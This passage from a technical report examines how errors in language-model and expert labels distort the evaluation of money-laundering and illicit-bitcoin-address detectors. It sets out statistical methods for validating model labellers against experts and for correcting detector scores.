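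Hassane Amadou, Legout and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting and Verifying Illicit Bitcoin Addresses from Underground Forum Discussions*, used a language model only for a first screening. They collected 23,882 bitcoin addresses from 42 million posts on HackForums, a cybercrime forum. Qwen3-30B read up to 20 posts about each address and flagged 2,606 addresses that seemed to involve crime. An expert then read every post about the flagged addresses, along with the surrounding discussion.

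The expert confirmed 2,438 addresses as illicit, rejected 98 and found too little evidence to decide on 70. That gives the model a precision of 93.6 percent, and the expert had to review only about a ninth of the addresses. These labels come with evidence that another person could check, unlike those in the Elliptic datasets, which rely on a company's private information.

To find out what the model had missed, the expert reviewed a random 200 of the 21,276 addresses it hadn't flagged. Eight of them, or 4 percent, were illicit. At that rate, about 851 of the unflagged addresses were illicit, so the model missed roughly a quarter of all the illicit ones. Its estimated recall is 74.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval, based on the sample, of about 60 to 85 percent. Hassane Amadou and colleagues call the 4 percent a false-negative rate, which could be misread as the share of illicit addresses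 that the model missed.

The estimated recall also depends on how a criminal address is defined. The posts explicitly linked four of the eight addresses to a criminal product or service, but the link for the other four depended on context, such as an advertisement in a user's signature. Counting only the four explicit cases would raise the estimated recall to 85 percent. The model tended to miss addresses whose criminal purpose was implied, so a detector trained on the confirmed list would have too few examples of them.

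The prompt had no option for a legitimate address. The model could choose a type of crime, "other" illicit goods, or "unclear", so an unflagged address is one whose purpose the model couldn't identify. The researchers call these addresses "unknown", and as in the Elliptic data, an unknown address may still be illicit.

Only one expert checked the addresses, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. The expert also knew that the model had flagged every address on the list, which may have made it easier to accept a doubtful one. A better design would mix flagged and unflagged addresses and hide the model's answers.

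The expert checked only whether each address was illicit. The model assigned the type of crime, such as fraud or malware, and the published dataset keeps those labels without review. A benchmark that asked systems to name the type of crime would therefore use a model's labels as its final answers, as would one built on RiskTagger's unreviewed ratings.

### What each source can certify

| Source of the labels | What a good score can certify | What it can't certify |
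|---|---|---|
| Tracing rule (23 AMLBench cases) | The system finds most of what the rule finds | The labelled accounts belonged to launderers |
| Security companies' tags (Bybit) | The system agrees with what investigators had identified | Untagged transfers were innocent |
| Simulator (AMLworld) | The system finds laundering as the simulator defines it | It would find real launderers |
| Model screening and expert review (HackForums) | The system recognises addresses that one expert judged illicit | It would find the kinds of address the model missed |
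| Model alone (RiskTagger, HackForums crime types) | The system agrees with the model | Either of them is right |

Only the simulator has reliable negative labels, so with the other sources an evaluator should have someone review a sample of the apparent false alarms before counting them as mistakes.

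## What do wrong labels do to an AI evaluation?

The number of wrong reference labels affects how much they distort an evaluation, but it matters even more whether the systems being tested tend to fail on the same items as the labeller.

### Random errors

Suppose a benchmark asks whether each account is involved in money laundering, and 16 percent of its reference labels are wrong, as they would be if the labeller agreed with experts 84 percent of the time and the experts were always right. Suppose also that the errors are random, unrelated to how hard an account is to classify or whether a detector gets it wrong.

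A detector gains a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong. If *a* is the detector's true accuracy and *e* is the share of wrong labels, then

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

A perfect detector scores 84 percent. One that is right 95 percent of the time scores 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16, or 80.6 percent. Tossing a coin still scores 50 percent.

When label errors are random, the better detector still scores higher on average, but by less. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that these errors multiply the expected gap between two detectors by 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the share of correct labels. Here the multiplier is 0.68, so a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.4 on average.

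Smaller gaps take more data to detect. Suppose two detectors are right 95 and 93 percent of the time and give different answers on 8 percent of accounts. With perfect labels, the expected gap would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance at about 760 accounts. With 16 percent of labels wrong, it would take about 1,660.

Dorner and Hardt prove that, for finding the better of two detectors, it is usually better to spend a fixed budget on labelling more accounts once than on having three experts label each account and taking the majority. If each expert is right 84 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 93 percent of the time, but it would take about 560 labels, three on each account, to match the statistical power of 300 accounts with one label each. Labelling more accounts doesn't correct the detectors' absolute scores, which stay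 too low.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in different countries, provides some evidence that rankings can withstand random errors. It describes 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at random, at the judge's observed error rates and at higher ones. The rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.93 to 0.98, depending on the error rate. The developers note that this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

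### Recall when launderers are rare

Even a small share of wrong labels can badly distort measured recall. In the earlier example of 100,000 accounts with 1,000 launderers, RiskTagger rated 588 of the launderers and 1,031 innocent accounts High. Suppose those ratings were used as the answer key to test a perfect detector, which flags exactly the 1,000 launderers. The detector would flag only 588 of the 1,619 accounts rated High, so its measured recall would be 36%, although its true recall is 100%.

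Only 588 of the perfect detector's flags would match the key, so its measured precision would be 59 percent. The key would contain 1,619 positives, and matching 588 of them would give the detector a measured recall of 36 percent. Its measured precision equals RiskTagger's recall, and its measured recall equals RiskTagger's precision. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, the detector's measured recall would be only 5 percent, even though its measured accuracy would be about 99 percent.

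### Mistakes that a detector shares with the labeller

Given enough data, random label errors at least leave the ranking intact, but errors shared by the labels and the detector may change it. The next table holds the share of wrong labels at 16 percent and varies only how many of the detector's mistakes fall on wrongly labelled accounts.

| Detector's true accuracy | Score if no mistakes are shared | Score if errors are random | Score if all its mistakes are shared |
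|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 84 percent | 84 percent | 84 percent |
| 95 percent | 79 percent | 80.6 percent | 89 percent |
| 90 percent | 74 percent | 77.2 percent | 94 percent |
| 84 percent | 68 percent | 73.1 percent | 100 percent |

A detector that makes exactly the same mistakes as the labeller scores 100 percent, 16 points more than a perfect detector. The ranking in the last column is the exact reverse of the true one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the ranking reverses in this way on any yes-or-no task if every detector is right wherever the labeller is right.

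In another, more realistic test, Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key for a multiple-choice exam used to rank ten leading models. Its answers were right 79 percent of the time. Its labels changed the ranking a lot but didn't reverse it.

An agreement rate alone therefore guarantees little about a ranking. At 84 percent agreement, a model's score could be up to 16 points too high or too low. An evaluator who knows nothing about the errors can be sure of the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 32 points. Dorner and colleagues note that leading models often differ by only a few points, so being sure of their order would require agreement above 99 percent.

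### When shared mistakes are likely

Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random guesses would have matched 33 percent of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

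That 60 percent figure doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no labels, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. For these labels, what matters is how often both models are wrong on the same account. Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to supply the answer key for the others. Each key overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of better models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. Using a labeller from a different company should help, but it probably won't remove the problem.

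The risk is greater if a model learned from the labeller's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained small "student" models on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students. When GPT-4o was paired with Gemini, each favoured its own student. On average, a judge gave its own student a win rate 24 to 28 percent above the mean of the two judges' figures. When GPT-4o was paired with Llama, the judges showed almost no bias, so the effect depends on the pair.

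That bias was strongest on subjective questions, where style matters, so it may not apply to account labels, which have no style. But if RiskTagger labelled both the training and test data, a detector that had learned RiskTagger's mistakes would score well for repeating them.

### Errors in one direction

RiskTagger's tendency to rate accounts too low would cause a more specific problem. In the 113-account sample, it rated 11 accounts High, while the experts rated 17 High, including 10 of RiskTagger's 11. The table compares three detectors, assuming that the experts were right and RiskTagger's labels were the answer key.

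| Detector | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags all 17 real High accounts | 59 percent | 91 percent | 93 percent |
| Flags only the 10 that RiskTagger also found | 100 percent | 91 percent | 99 percent |
| Copies RiskTagger | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

The best detector ranks last because the benchmark scores it against RiskTagger's labels, some of which are wrong. It flags seven launderers that RiskTagger missed, which count as false alarms, and correctly clears Bybit's own account, which counts as a miss. A developer who used this benchmark to choose between versions of a detector would end up with one that ignored money moving along a single path, the pattern all seven accounts shared.

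An expert who reviewed the seven false alarms would discover this, but would miss any mistakes that the detector and the labeller share. To find those, the expert would also need to check some accounts on which the two agree.

### What happened when researchers corrected real benchmarks

The best-known early study is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). The researchers used software to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then asked five people to check each one. On average, at least 3.3 percent of a test set's labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, about 6 percent were wrong, and a closer review by experts suggested nearly 20 percent.

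Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image models on ImageNet as a whole. But when the models were ranked only on the mislabelled photographs, using the corrected labels, the top model fell to 29th place and the lowest-ranked model rose to first. The larger models were better at reproducing the labelling mistakes. If mislabelled photographs had made up about 9 percent of the test instead of 3, the small ResNet-18 model would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50. The models are now very old, but the result shows that systems can share errors with human labellers too.

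Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for errors in four datasets that test whether a text is consistent with its source. They had language models relabel the items, and two experts reviewed those where the models disagreed with the original labels. Between 6 and 21 percent of the original labels were wrong. With the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from third to first among nine models, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original kind of labels, fell from second to eighth.

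This probably overstates GPT-4's improvement. The experts looked only at items where the language models disagreed with the original label, so any error the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the answer key. The two experts had also co-written the paper, and before discussing their answers they agreed on only 76 percent of the disputed items. Still, DeBERTa's fall is what one would expect if it had learned the annotators' mistakes.

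More recent corrections have changed scores by much more than Northcutt and colleagues' did. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of physics benchmarks. On three of them, the auditors attributed 148 of 152 apparent model errors to the benchmark or its grading software. On a fourth, HLE-Physics, fixing these problems and dropping flawed questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3 to 78.7 percent and Claude Fable 5's from 47.0 to 75.7 percent. The gap between the two models grew from 0.3 to 3 percentage points, which is consistent with the idea that bad labels hide differences.

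Strong models can now correctly answer most of the items that a benchmark has mislabelled. According to *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), experts changed the labels of 211 items in a test of word meanings. GPT-5.5 gained 190 points from the changes and lost 5. Models had helped choose which items the experts reviewed, so the experts may have missed errors that the models also made.

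### Which results survive?

Wrong labels usually distort scores more than rankings, but not always. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), correcting the labels raised the score of the best of 103 vision models from 62.5 to 70.5 percent, but only about one pair of models in twenty changed order (Kendall's tau = 0.90). Corrections were more disruptive in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), where fixing a benchmark for writing database queries changed the scores of 16 AI agents by between −7 and +31 percent of their original values and significantly reordered the agents.

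The choice of models could explain part of this difference. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a high rank correlation is easier to get when the systems vary widely in quality, even if the labels can't separate the best ones. In tests of search engines with labels from GPT-4, *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found much lower correlations on measures that give more weight to the top-ranked engines. A high correlation across fifty detectors therefore doesn't mean that a developer can rely on the labels to choose between the best two.

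Systems that are better than their labels are the hardest to evaluate. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) argues that this is true whether a person or a machine made the labels, because improving on them means disagreeing with them. For a yes-or-no task with 16 percent of labels wrong, the effects are as follows:

| Result | If the errors are random | If the errors follow a pattern |
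|---|---|---|
| Order of two models more than 32 points apart | Reliable with enough data | Reliable with enough data |
| Order of two models a few points apart | Reliable, but needs about twice the data | Can reverse |
| A good model's accuracy | Too low | Up to 16 points too low or too high |
| Recall on rare launderers | Far too low | Can be far too low or too high |
| A model better than the labeller | Ranked correctly, but scores at most 84 percent on average | Can rank below a copy of the labeller |

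A detector that scores well above 84 percent on a large test set of this kind must therefore share some of the labeller's mistakes.

### False findings from model labels

Researchers also use model labels to answer questions about the data, such as whether launderers use one bridge more than another. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often this leads to wrong conclusions. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 social science labelling tasks. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, first with human labels and then with the models' labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

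Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time. With GPT-4o's labels, the test found a significant difference in 26 percent of the cases where the human labels showed none. It missed 32 percent of the differences that the human labels did show, and reversed the direction of another 4 percent.

Completely random labels missed nearly all the real differences but produced false ones only 8 percent of the time. Model labels can produce false differences because their errors follow a pattern. For example, if money crossing one bridge usually moved along a single path, RiskTagger would underrate the accounts involved and make that bridge look cleaner than it was.

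On one task, even a model with an F1 of 93 out of 100 led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion didn't correlate with how well the human annotators agreed with each other. It was highest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where false positives approached 70 percent.

The 31 percent figure is partly due to strict scoring. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong whenever the two sets of labels fell on different sides of the significance threshold, even if the estimates were nearly the same. They also treated the human labels as correct, although they had removed items on which annotators disagreed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models did better than smaller ones, so current models may have a lower error rate.

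Researchers can also often get the answer they prefer through their choice of model and prompt. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. A company evaluating its own detector could similarly try several labellers and report only the most favourable result. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

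## How should agreement with experts be tested?

A validation study should measure how often a labeller is right on the accounts it will be used on, including those it would overlook. The RiskTagger comparison couldn't measure this because two of the system's authors rated 113 accounts that the system had collected. A better study needs outside experts and accounts from several thefts, chosen independently of the system.

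### Writing the definitions first

The evaluator should define each label before anyone applies it. The definitions need rulings on hard cases, such as an account that belongs to an exchange, or one whose only transfers to or from a thief had zero value. RiskTagger and its experts disagreed about both. The definitions should also cover people whom a launderer paid for ordinary work, and specify what evidence makes an account High instead of Medium. Experts need a "can't tell" option so that they don't have to choose a middle rating when evidence is missing.

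Fixing the rulings early prevents the evaluator from choosing the ones that favour the labeller. A short pilot will show where the definitions are unclear. Han and colleagues had their annotators complete 350 practice tasks and required 80 percent accuracy before the main work began. The final result should exclude the pilot accounts, because the experts will have discussed them.

### Sampling accounts that the labeller passed over

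The sample should come from the whole population that the labels will describe. Banks have a procedure for this called below-the-line testing, in which investigators review some of the accounts that scored too low to trigger an alert from the monitoring system. The Dutch Banking Association explains that precision is usually the only measure a bank can calculate directly once a system is running. Banks have to estimate recall, and below-the-line samples are one way to do that.

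Because launderers are rare, the evaluator can review a larger share of the flagged accounts, then weight the results to correct for it. Suppose a labeller flags 1,000 of 100,000 accounts:

| Group | Accounts | Reviewed | Suspicious, according to experts | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 800 |
| Passed over | 99,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 495 |

Experts found 80 percent of the reviewed flags suspicious, which suggests 800 suspicious transactions among all those flagged. They found only 0.5 percent of the reviewed unflagged transactions suspicious, but the unflagged group is so large that this rate would still mean 495 suspicious transactions. Estimated recall is therefore 800 / (800 + 495), or 62 percent. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 240 / 245, or 98 percent.

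The estimate is rough because it depends on five accounts. The 95 percent interval for 5 in 1,000 runs from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent, so recall could be from 41 to 79 percent. Even if experts reviewed 300 of the passed-over accounts and found no launderers, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which would be 990 missed launderers.

Dividing the passed-over accounts into groups can make the recall estimate more precise. With RiskTagger, the evaluator could sample a larger share of the accounts that dealt with a Medium account, since the trace stops there, and a smaller share of the rest. Each sampled account then counts as ten accounts if its chance of selection was 1 in 10, or as a hundred if it was 1 in 100. Investigators may find more mistakes by also checking accounts that look suspicious, but those accounts can't be used in the recall estimate unless their chance of selection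 is known.

The Dutch Banking Association also recommends sorting the missed cases by type of laundering, to check whether they are concentrated in one type. Analysts have to do this themselves, because the system's explanations of low scores reveal little about the behaviour it missed.

### Using three independent experts

At least three experts should label every account in the sample. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) explains that with only two experts, there is no consensus to compare the model with, and the result depends heavily on each expert's habits.

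The experts should have no stake in the result. They should work alone, without seeing the model's label or reasons, because people tend to accept a label they have already seen. They should have all the available evidence, even if the model saw less. If they saw only the model's input, they could check its reasoning but might miss labels that are wrong because a record was missing.

The evaluator should save every rating before the experts talk to each other and use these ratings to measure how often the experts agree, since discussion would inflate that figure. The experts can then discuss their disagreements and settle on a final label for each one, which the evaluator uses to calculate precision and recall. If they can't settle a case, the evaluator should report the results with and without it.

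### Testing on whole cases

Accounts from the same theft often share a laundering method, so a labeller that handles one correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. If developers adjust the prompt on half of a theft's accounts and test it on the other half, the result will be weak evidence of how well the labeller will handle the next theft. The test should consist of thefts that weren't used in development. Some should be more recent than the model's training data, and some should involve a blockchain that the developers didn't use.

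The confidence interval should also treat each theft as a unit. Suppose experts review 100 accounts from each of four thefts, and the labeller agrees with them on 95, 90, 85 and 60 percent of the accounts, an average of 82.5 percent. The margin of error is about 4 points if the 400 accounts are treated as independent, but about 25 points if the four thefts are treated as the sample. The larger margin better reflects how uncertain agreement on a fifth theft would be.

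With more thefts, the evaluator can use a bootstrap. A computer draws thefts at random from the set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original study, and then recalculates the agreement rate. It repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

### How many accounts?

The required sample depends on the rarest rating that matters, which for RiskTagger is High. The usual formula for the number needed is

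*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected recall and *d* is the margin of error. RiskTagger's recall on High accounts was 10 out of 17, or 59 percent. Estimating it to within 5 points takes about 370 accounts that experts rate High, and estimating it to within 10 points takes about 93.

RiskTagger's 5 percent sample had only 17, so the whole dataset probably contains about 340, fewer than the study needs. About 180 would be enough for someone interested only in the Bybit dataset, because sampling half of a small population leaves less uncertainty. But a developer wants to know how RiskTagger will perform on other thefts, which requires more cases.

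Finding 370 High accounts would also mean reviewing about 2,500 accounts chosen in the same way, since the experts rated 15 percent of the sample High. At half an hour each, that is more than 1,200 hours per expert. Concentrating on accounts that RiskTagger rated High or Medium would cut the number to about 550, since the experts rated 17 of the 25 such accounts in the sample High. The study would still need a separate sample of the Low, None and unreached accounts to find High accounts that RiskTagger missed.

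If results within a theft are correlated, the study needs more High accounts than the formula gives. The required number is the formula's answer multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of High accounts from each theft and *r* is the correlation between results within a theft. If *r* is only 0.05, a study with 37 High accounts per theft needs about 1,040 of them, from 28 thefts. With 10 per theft, it needs about 540, from 54 thefts. For a fixed amount of expert time, it is better to review fewer accounts from each theft and include more thefts.

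### The alternative annotator test

Once the labels are in, the evaluator has to decide whether the model can replace an expert. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test for this decision. It compares the model with each expert in turn, using the other experts as the standard:

1. Leave out one expert, A. For each account, calculate how many of the remaining experts match the model's label and how many match A's.
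2. Let *f* be the share of accounts on which the model matches the others at least as well as A does. Let *h* be the share on which A matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
3. Test the null hypothesis that *f* ≤ *h* − *ε* against the alternative that *f* > *h* − *ε*. The allowance *ε* lets the model do slightly worse than A, because it costs less.
4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure).
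5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

The test in step 3 is a paired t-test. For each account, the difference is 1 if A did better, −1 if the model did better and 0 if they tied. With *n* accounts, an average difference of *d* and a standard deviation of *s*,

*t* = (*d* − *ε*) / (*s* / √*n*)

Suppose the model and A tie on 75 of 100 accounts, A does better on 15 and the model does better on 10. Then *f* is 0.85, *h* is 0.90, *d* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.5. Calderon and colleagues suggest an *ε* of 0.2 for experts, which makes *t* −3.0. The probability of a result this favourable to the model under the null hypothesis is about 0.002, so the model wins against A. With the *ε* of 0.1 that they suggest for crowdworkers, *t* is −1.0 and the model doesn't win.

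The choice of *ε* can therefore decide the outcome. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, and say that the choice should take into account how serious mistakes would be. The larger allowance makes sense when a model will save expensive expert time and a few extra mistakes do little harm. For an answer key used to grade other systems, 0.1 or less seems more appropriate, because mistakes in the key affect every later score.

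Rare labels cause a worse problem. Suppose all three experts agree that 10 of 100 accounts are suspicious, and a labeller never flags any. It ties with each expert on 90 accounts and loses on 10. With an *ε* of 0.2, *t* is about −3.3, so under the test the labeller beats all three experts and passes, even though it misses every suspicious account.

Something similar happened in one of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used. People gave 89 percent of the summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral, the model that passed, also gave mostly top scores, while the other models gave them only about 30 percent of the time. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the items to correct for such imbalances. An evaluator could also run the test on a sample with equal numbers of suspicious and innocent accounts, where a labeller that never flags anyone would fail.

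On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompt. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old. Within the skin lesion dataset, every model tested passed the test for questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. A model that labels transactions for money laundering might likewise pass for fund flows and fail for timing, so each type of judgement needs its own test.

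Nobody can run the test on RiskTagger's published results, because there were only two experts and the paper doesn't give their separate ratings. A bank with only one trusted investigator can instead recruit less experienced analysts and test whether the model matches the investigator better than the analysts do.

### When different experts label different accounts

The original test needs the same experts to label every item, which is awkward for a bank whose analysts rotate. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement, although each item still needs at least three human labels. The method draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement, and repeats the process hundreds of times.

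The model passes if alpha falls by less than an allowed margin in at least 95 percent of the repeats. The default margin is a tenth of the experts' disagreement. If their alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. On one dataset of photographs with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. About 100 items were often enough, though yes-or-no labels need more.

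Passing the test means little if the experts hardly agree with each other. In simulations, even random labels could pass when alpha among the human labellers was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The bank staff who judged 12 difficult laundering cases in the 2023 experiment had an estimated kappa of about 0.03. A bank whose experts agree this little needs clearer definitions or better evidence before it tests a model.

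### Comparison with the range of human agreement

A simpler approach is to check whether the model's agreement with experts falls within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* for language models that graded scientific formulas. Five experts labelled 135 items for each of three grading tasks. The models' kappas with the experts' majority label were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, all within the range for pairs of experts.

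This is good evidence that the models were not much worse than the experts, but the standard is lenient. Comparing the models with a majority label gave them an advantage over the experts, as it did for Vowels and colleagues' judge. One careless expert would also widen the range, making it easier for a model to fall within it. Comparing the models with each expert separately would remove the advantage, and reporting the kappa for every pair would reveal a careless expert.

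Han and colleagues used a stricter version, which classed a model as "human-like" if its kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average. But three annotators form only three pairs, which is too few to estimate a standard deviation well. One model with a kappa of 0.804 was classed as "super-consistent", while another with 0.806 was classed as human-like. Such small differences shouldn't decide which model a bank uses.

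### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

All of these comparisons treat the experts as the standard. Some statistical models instead treat everyone as fallible, and estimate each labeller's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known one in 1979. For "suspicious" and "innocent" labels, it works as follows:

1. Give each account a provisional label by majority vote.
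2. Use the provisional labels to estimate how common launderers are and how often each labeller makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each account is a launderer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each account according to its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose current estimates are that 10 percent of accounts belong to launderers, and that each of three labellers flags 80 percent of launderers' accounts and 5 percent of innocent ones. The first two labellers flag an account and the third clears it. The probability that an account belongs to a launderer and gets these labels is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0128. The probability that it is innocent and gets them is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0021. The probability that this account belongs to a launderer is therefore about 86 percent.

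Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two labellers can be enough if they label two groups with different shares of launderers. In a group where the share is *p*, the fraction of accounts that both labellers flag is

*p* × *s*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *w*₁*w*₂

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their recalls and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the shares of innocent accounts they wrongly flag. Similar equations give the fractions that only one of them flags. Two groups provide six equations, which is enough to solve for the six unknowns: two recalls, two false-positive rates and two values of *p*.

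The method assumes that each labeller is equally accurate in both groups. This assumption is doubtful if one group consists of accounts close to a theft and the other of ordinary accounts, because innocent accounts are harder to recognise as innocent when they are near a theft.

Both methods also assume that the labellers' mistakes are independent once the true label is known. A simplified case shows what happens when they aren't. If labellers are equally accurate on launderers and innocent accounts, and their errors are independent, then

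2*g* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

where *a* and *b* are two labellers' accuracies and *g* is how often they agree. Three labellers provide three of these equations, which is enough to calculate all three accuracies. The table applies them to a model and two experts. In the last column, half of the model's mistakes are also expert A's mistakes, perhaps because both rely on the same list of warning signs.

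| Labeller | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if the model and expert A share half their mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 80 percent | 80 percent | 89 percent |
| Expert A | 80 percent | 80 percent | 89 percent |
| Expert B | 90 percent | 90 percent | 81 percent |

The shared mistakes raise the agreement between the model and expert A from 68 to 80 percent. The calculation treats the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy, so the best labeller appears to be the worst. With only three labellers, the equations can fit the data perfectly even when mistakes are shared. A fourth labeller adds data that may reveal the correlation, but it can't always show which labellers are right.

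These methods are useful for combining labels from people who work in different ways, but risky for validating a language model against experts who follow the same guidance. Adding some accounts whose status is known from a seized server would let the evaluator check the estimates and count the shared mistakes directly.

### Validation without human labels

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, proposes a way to validate labels without experts. A model labels a text, then writes new texts that fit the label. If the new texts resemble the original closely enough, the label counts as valid. A program measures the resemblance by converting each text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

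The method also requires that the model nearly always recovers the label it started with when it labels its own new texts, and that texts written for different labels are clearly different from each other.

Hansen tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on sentences from financial news that people had labelled positive, neutral or negative. Where all the people had agreed, the method validated 82 percent of the model's labels, and the model matched the human labels 92 percent of the time. Where people had often disagreed, the figures were 68 and 65 percent. The human label for every disputed sentence was neutral, and Hansen argues that some of these sentences did contain news that could move a share price. That may be right, but the method compares a model with itself, so a pass can't show that the people were wrong.

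The requirement that texts for different labels be distinct also seems too easy to meet. The paper compares the similarity between two sets of texts with a threshold calculated from further texts for the same two labels. About 95 percent of such tests should pass even if the labels are indistinguishable. All 30 passed in the main sentiment experiments, including a test of "mostly negative" against "negative" for a news article. In that case, however, the model recovered "mostly negative" from its own texts only 7 percent of the time, a failure that the other requirement detected.

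For transaction data, a pass would show at most that an account fits the model's representation of a launderer. RiskTagger mistakenly rated Bybit's own account High, and that rating would pass because a model could easily generate similar records for an imaginary launderer. The method could help find vague labels before experts start work, but it can't replace the experts.

### Repeating the test

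A validation result applies to one combination of model, prompt and input data. After a change to any of these, the evaluator should relabel the same accounts, compare the results, and repeat the checks for unstable ratings and for the influence of risk scores. Measuring whether accuracy has improved can take little expert time, because only accounts whose labels changed can affect the difference. If a new prompt changes 2,000 of 100,000 labels, experts need to review only a sample of those 2,000.

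The evaluator should hide the test accounts from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the prompt to fit them. The evaluator should also add new cases regularly, even if the labeller hasn't changed, because launderers change their methods.

In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor models, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), and replaces guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering. The FDIC expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

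However, the guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, which includes language models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the reason, which is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC said the regulators planned to request information about how banks use them. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that the OCC had issued a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of AI, but that the framework set no new expectations for banks.

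US supervisors therefore don't seem to have set a validation standard for language models that label transactions. The guidance presumably still applies to a conventional detector that a bank trains on those labels, so the bank may have to validate the detector more formally than the labels used to train it.

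## How can a few expert labels correct many model labels?

An evaluator with thousands of model labels and a few hundred expert labels can use the expert labels to correct a detector's score. Comparing the two kinds of label on items that have both shows how far the model's labels distort the score, and the evaluator can adjust for that distortion. This corrects only the overall score and doesn't fix mistakes in individual model labels.

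Suppose a language model labels 10,000 transactions, and a detector's verdicts match 81 percent of those labels. The model and a team of experts then each label another 300 transactions, drawn at random from the same population. On these, the detector's verdicts match 88 percent of the experts' labels and 81 percent of the model's. The experts' labels differ from the model's on 16 percent of the 300.

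There are only two possible labels, so wherever the experts and the model disagree, one counts the detector as right and the other counts it as wrong. The two kinds of disagreement add up to 16 points and differ by 7, so they must be 11.5 and 4.5 (rounded to the nearest half point):

| | Model's label: detector right | Model's label: detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' label: detector right | 76.5 percent | 11.5 percent | 88 percent |
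| Experts' label: detector wrong | 4.5 percent | 7.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Total | 81 percent | 19 percent | 100 percent |

The model's labels alone would give a score of 81 percent, which is 7 points below the experts' figure, even though the margin of error would be less than one point.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

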